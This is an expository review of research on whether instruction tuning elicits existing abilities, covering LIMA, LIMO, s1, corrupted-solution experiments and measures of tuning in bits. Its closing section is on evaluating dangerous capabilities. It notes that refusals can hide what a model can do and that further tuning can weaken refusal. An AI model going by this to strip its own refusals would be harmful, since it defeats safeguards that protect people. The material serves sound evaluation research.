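Recent base models score much higher before tuning than those of the FLAN years did. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested two small ones with chains of thought before and after tuning them on about 123,000 ordinary instruction examples. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B went from 79.9% to 80.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 56.3% to 58.4%. In 2022, PaLM 540B needed worked examples to reach about 58%. Changes in pretraining data probably account for much of this progress, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much came from worked solutions in that data.

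The 24-point gap between Qwen and Llama is also a reason not to generalize from one family of models. According to Du and colleagues, Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy even when the rewards do not track correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any gain from them has to come from what the model already knew or from a side effect of the training procedure. The size of the gain should therefore depend on what each family learned in pretraining.

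Evidence is mixed on whether the gains from reinforcement learning with real rewards depend on the model family. In experiments by Karan and Du, this training added 29 and 24 points to the Qwen models' MATH-500 scores under ordinary sampling, but less than one point to Phi's. Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-3B with the same recipe, and all three gained about 13 points, although Llama started from 46% and the Qwen models from 71% and 76%.

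Much of the sampling and steering evidence comes from Qwen models, which were strong at mathematics before tuning. FLAN's T5 models were not, so this evidence may not apply to them.

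## How little tuning is enough, and what that means for testing models

Another argument that tuning elicits existing abilities is based on how little tuning is used. If a small amount of training can't teach a complex ability but still produces large gains, the model must already have had the ability. OpenAI argued along these lines about InstructGPT. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT on about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the pretraining budget, and by 2025 researchers were getting large gains in mathematics from about a thousand examples.

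The gains are real, so the argument depends on whether a little training can teach a model something new. Tuning data can be a tiny percentage of pretraining data and still be large, since two billion tokens of English would fill about 15,000 novels. Even a single sentence can teach something if the learner has everything else it needs. Suppose a model can add and multiply but doesn't know which to do first, so it works out 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right and gets 20. A one-line rule would supply what the model lacked, although it already had most of the skill. A large gain from little training is therefore good evidence that the model already had most of the parts of an ability, but not that it had all of them.

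### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized the argument as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, the later training that makes it a useful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

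"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMA 65B model tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 test prompts, people judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and they tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 dialogues to the tuning data greatly improved the model's longer conversations.

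This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a few examples would also be enough if models learn quickly. The study also measured which responses people preferred, and that can differ greatly from which responses are correct.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mainly ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the tuned models were no more accurate than their base models on factual questions, exams and programming, and were sometimes less accurate. This supports the hypothesis's claim that tuning changes style but not knowledge, though it weakens the evidence from human preference ratings. The exception was that training on 6,000 synthetic questions resembling those in one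 factual test greatly improved accuracy on that test.

LIMA's own data had a similar effect in mathematics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to those problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

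### Tuning without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank. The models could learn what a good response looks like, but not which response belongs to which instruction. Removing the instructions entirely avoids the question of how few would be too few.

They then used an automatic judge to compare each model with a copy that had received ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

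| Tuning | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| GSM8K problems and solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poem titles and poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Some responses begin by restating the instruction, which might have revealed the instruction each response was paired with. Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these restatements, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed.

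Llama 2 could already match instructions with responses before any tuning. In 80.4% of random pairs, it gave a higher probability to the right response than to a response written for a different instruction. After instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4%. The base model's problem was that it gave even higher probabilities to continuations that weren't responses at all. Three handwritten rules corrected much of this. They gradually raised the probability of stopping, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons.

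Training that never pairs an instruction with a response can't teach a model that pairing, so if the model follows instructions afterward, that is good evidence that the tuning elicited an ability it already had. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes the same kind of tuning and reaches the same conclusion. The models' pretraining data may have contained instructions, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data.

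However, this evidence concerns instruction following, not reasoning. The nearest test with reasoning benchmarks is less informative. Alajrami and colleagues deleted, replaced, shuffled or misspelled words in every instruction in their tuning data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0% on GSM8K after tuning on this data. But tuning on clean instructions had raised its score by less than a point, so there was almost no gain to lose.

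### A thousand examples of reasoning

Two papers from early 2025 extended the small-data argument to competition mathematics. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from an initial pool of tens of millions. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 from about 59,000. Both teams tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions. The s1 solutions came from Google's Gemini, and the LIMO solutions came from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1.

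| Test | Before LIMO | After LIMO | Before s1 | After s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 92.6 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 66.7 | 49.0 | 56.6 |

The two "before" columns describe the same model, yet they differ by 10 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem and Muennighoff and colleagues made one. The gains are still much larger than this disagreement. (LIMO's abstract gives a rise on AIME from 6.5%, but that was the score of the same model after tuning on 100,000 examples from another dataset.)

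Both teams argue that the model already acquired its reasoning ability in pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but less mathematics in its pretraining, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, so the examples alone weren't enough to produce the ability. But this result doesn't settle whether the examples elicited an existing ability or taught a new one, since a better-prepared model should also learn more from each new example.

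LIMO and s1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than a base model. Alibaba had already tuned that model, so the ability to reason at length could have come partly from the earlier tuning. LIMO and s1 are therefore evidence that a strong instruction-tuned model needs few examples to start reasoning at length, which is a narrower claim than the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The number of examples also doesn't reflect the work of choosing them. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then selected for variety and long solutions. A model tuned on a random 1,000 examples from their cleaned pool scored 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for one tuned on the selected examples.

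Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%. With so few problems, the test could have missed a substantial benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek tuned on 800,000 examples reached 72.6%. The first thousand examples added about 23 points, and the model tuned on 800 times as many scored about 23 points higher still. Different teacher models may explain part of the second gap, because another model tuned on only 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 reached 63.3%.

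### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

The model that graded the solutions in s1 marked only 53.6% of them correct. If tuning on wrong solutions makes a model better at mathematics, that model must be gaining something from them other than correct mathematics.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged training solutions in different ways to find out which features matter for tuning. They tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

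| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed with their sentences | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |

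The paper lists the starting model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2. The correction matters a little because it changes the effect of training on shuffled steps from a small loss to a two-point gain.

After 70% of the digits were replaced, about 37% were still right, because some of the replacements were correct by chance. The model couldn't have learned arithmetic from solutions like that, yet it still gained almost eight points, so it must have known the arithmetic already. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and the content of each step has little effect.

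That conclusion has limits. Replacing every digit destroyed the model's performance, presumably because it had learned to write random numbers. A wrong final answer is also a mild form of damage, because a long solution can contain many good steps before or after the mistake.

The model apparently took from the examples a way to organise an attempt: try an approach, check it, and go back when it fails. Deleting the reasoning steps removed those demonstrations, and tuning on the tidy write-ups that remained lowered accuracy by almost five points. The results are strong evidence that tuning elicited arithmetic the model could already do, but they don't show whether it could already organise its work this way or learned to do so from tuning.

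### Where a little data falls short

If tuning only taught a format, its benefits should level off once the model had learned that format. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using between 100 and 10,000 examples for mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that combine several facts. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

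$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. With an invented b of 5, ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by about 1.58, so a score of 30% becomes 48%. The law must break down eventually, because accuracy can't pass 100%, but performance had not levelled off in the range they tested.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the mistakes that Llama 3 models made. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and calculation kept falling up to the full training set. In the earlier formula, more data was raising c, the accuracy of the chains. This contradicts the idea that a handful of examples is enough. It doesn't settle whether the model was learning to reason or becoming more reliable at something it could already do, and they allow for both.

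Small models provide a different kind of counter-evidence. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) further trained instruction-tuned models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared training on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

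| Model | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Models of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones with long solutions. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size, which again suggests that examples work best on subjects the model has already learned. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9% with a mixture of one long solution for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone.

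Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found that tuning on long solutions often made a model worse than it was before, which the comparisons above don't show. They tuned nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, Gemma 3 1B had about a quarter of its original accuracy in mathematics. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, though it passed its starting score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. The smallest models never recovered, and with all 220,000 examples Gemma finished at 15%, down from 24%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B at 11%, down from 14%.

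Qwen models picked up the style of long reasoning well before the skill. After 8,000 examples, they reflected on their own work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. On invented arithmetic problems that needed no special knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points of accuracy while its responses grew from 600 to 3,600 tokens. Luo and colleagues argue that longer responses gave the models more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and nothing corrects a mistake, 20 steps all succeed 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%.

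The 14-billion-parameter model's decline after training on 8,000 examples is hard to reconcile with the large gains from LIMO and s1. Those gains came from a model more than twice as large, trained only on selected, difficult problems. Luo and colleagues also cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, half the limit that Ye and colleagues allowed, which could have stopped some models before they reached an answer. Whatever the explanation, a small amount of reasoning data does not reliably bring out reasoning, even in models that already solve half the problems.

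### Measuring tuning in bits

Examples and tokens are both crude units, since one example can be much more informative than another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information instead. They ask for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

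$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge \delta\}.$$

Here P is a program, its length is in bits, and P_θ is the same program with access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without a pretrained model.

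The program uses the model to compress its stored prompts and training examples. A token that the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the training loss from the beginning in different units. A token with probability 0.90 takes 0.15 bits and one with probability 0.15 takes 2.74 bits, so text the model already predicts well adds very little to the program's size.

Tuning can't add more information to a model than the training data and code contain, because anyone with those and the original model can repeat the tuning. Counting the changes to a model's parameters is therefore a misleading way to measure tuning. Storing one bit of change for each of SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters takes about 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in the study takes only 30 million.

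Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, mostly using versions saved after the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, that was before the mid-training that included Flan data. None of the three scored above 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 90 words of uncompressed English) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Gaining another 6 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes.

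English, arithmetic and a method for solving word problems can't fit into 545 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly all of this. The premise that a little training can't teach a complex ability is much more convincing when the amount of training is stated in bytes. But 545 bytes can easily hold the missing rule about multiplying first, or an instruction to write out steps and mark the answer.

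Other results fit the hypothesis less well. SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K levelled off at 58.4%, and reaching that level took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The same model reached 82.8% after its developers' full post-training (instruction tuning and other training after pretraining). The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, so the model may have learned methods that no program in the study had brought out. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training mainly made good performance easier to reach. The post-trained version needed a program of about 10,000 bits, whereas the pretrained version needed 5 million bits to reach a lower maximum.

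Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the continuing gains Raghavendra reported don't refute their version of the hypothesis, because a task can require little information for a good score but much more for an excellent one. They also decline to set a length below which tuning counts as superficial. Whether tuning is superficial is therefore a question of degree, and the answer depends on the model, the task and the target score.

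The lengths of these programs are only upper limits on the shortest possible length, because no method can find the shortest program in general. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which can be much greater than its length suggests.

### What a low score can establish

A low score from an untuned model is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because 545 bytes of tuning can raise a score by more than 40 points. The model may only need a clearer request or a few examples.

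A low score after tuning isn't conclusive either. Someone who tuned Qwen2.5-14B on only 8,000 long solutions would have found a loss and missed the large gain that came with more data. Tuning can also interfere with an ability that the model retains internally. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes models whose judgements about texts became worse after post-training. The researchers swapped the text's internal representations between the base and post-trained versions. From the middle of the network onward, the swap did not change the judgement, so those representations had stayed largely interchangeable. Post-training had changed how the model used them when it processed the question. The study calls this only partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the change began in the early layers and affected more than the format of the answer.

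Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, citing 2024 work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If one of two "untuned" models was trained on a kind of question and the other wasn't, the difference between their scores partly reflects that training. Tuning both on the same examples before the test reduces that advantage, but the examples need to be relevant to the test. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K differed by 32 points depending on whether the thousand tuning examples came from LIMA or from GSM8K.

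In the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead after such tuning, at every amount of data. But the same data can suit one model better than another. Li, Yue and colleagues found that after tuning on short solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 33.1% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 31.5%. After tuning on long solutions, the larger model led by 35.2% to 32.5%. The gaps are small, but the ranking reversed. It is fairer to try several kinds and amounts of data on every model, spending the same effort on each, and compare the best results.

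Tests for dangerous abilities face the same uncertainty, and a wrong result matters more. Refusals add to the uncertainty because a model that declines to answer can score as badly as one that doesn't know the answer. It takes little training to teach a model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests in LIMA's training data, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. That result doesn't measure what the model could do if it complied. The experiments described earlier showed that even further tuning on mathematics can weaken refusal.

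How hard evaluators need to try depends on what other people will be able to do with the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can tune it. Tuning s1 took only 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors, so testing an open-weight model without tuning it would miss an obvious risk. If people can only use a model through a company's service, prompting and repeated sampling are the more relevant methods, unless the service also offers tuning or someone steals the weights.

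Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a way to define the risk of releasing weights. It is the difference between the length of the shortest program that performs a harmful task without the model and the length of the shortest one that does so with it:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

If the difference is small, the release does little to make the task easier. But nobody can calculate the difference, because estimating the first term means finding the shortest program that works without any pretrained model. Evaluators can only find an upper bound on the second term. A successful attempt proves that a program of that length is enough, but if an attempt fails, a better prompt or dataset might still have worked. A negative result is therefore meaningful only alongside the methods, data and computing power the evaluators tried.

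Tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate what the original model could do. If they train a model on examples of a harmful task and it then succeeds, they may have taught it the ability. This matters when they want to know what the model can do as its developer supplies it. It matters much less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do the same training. The important question is then how much data, skill and money that training takes.
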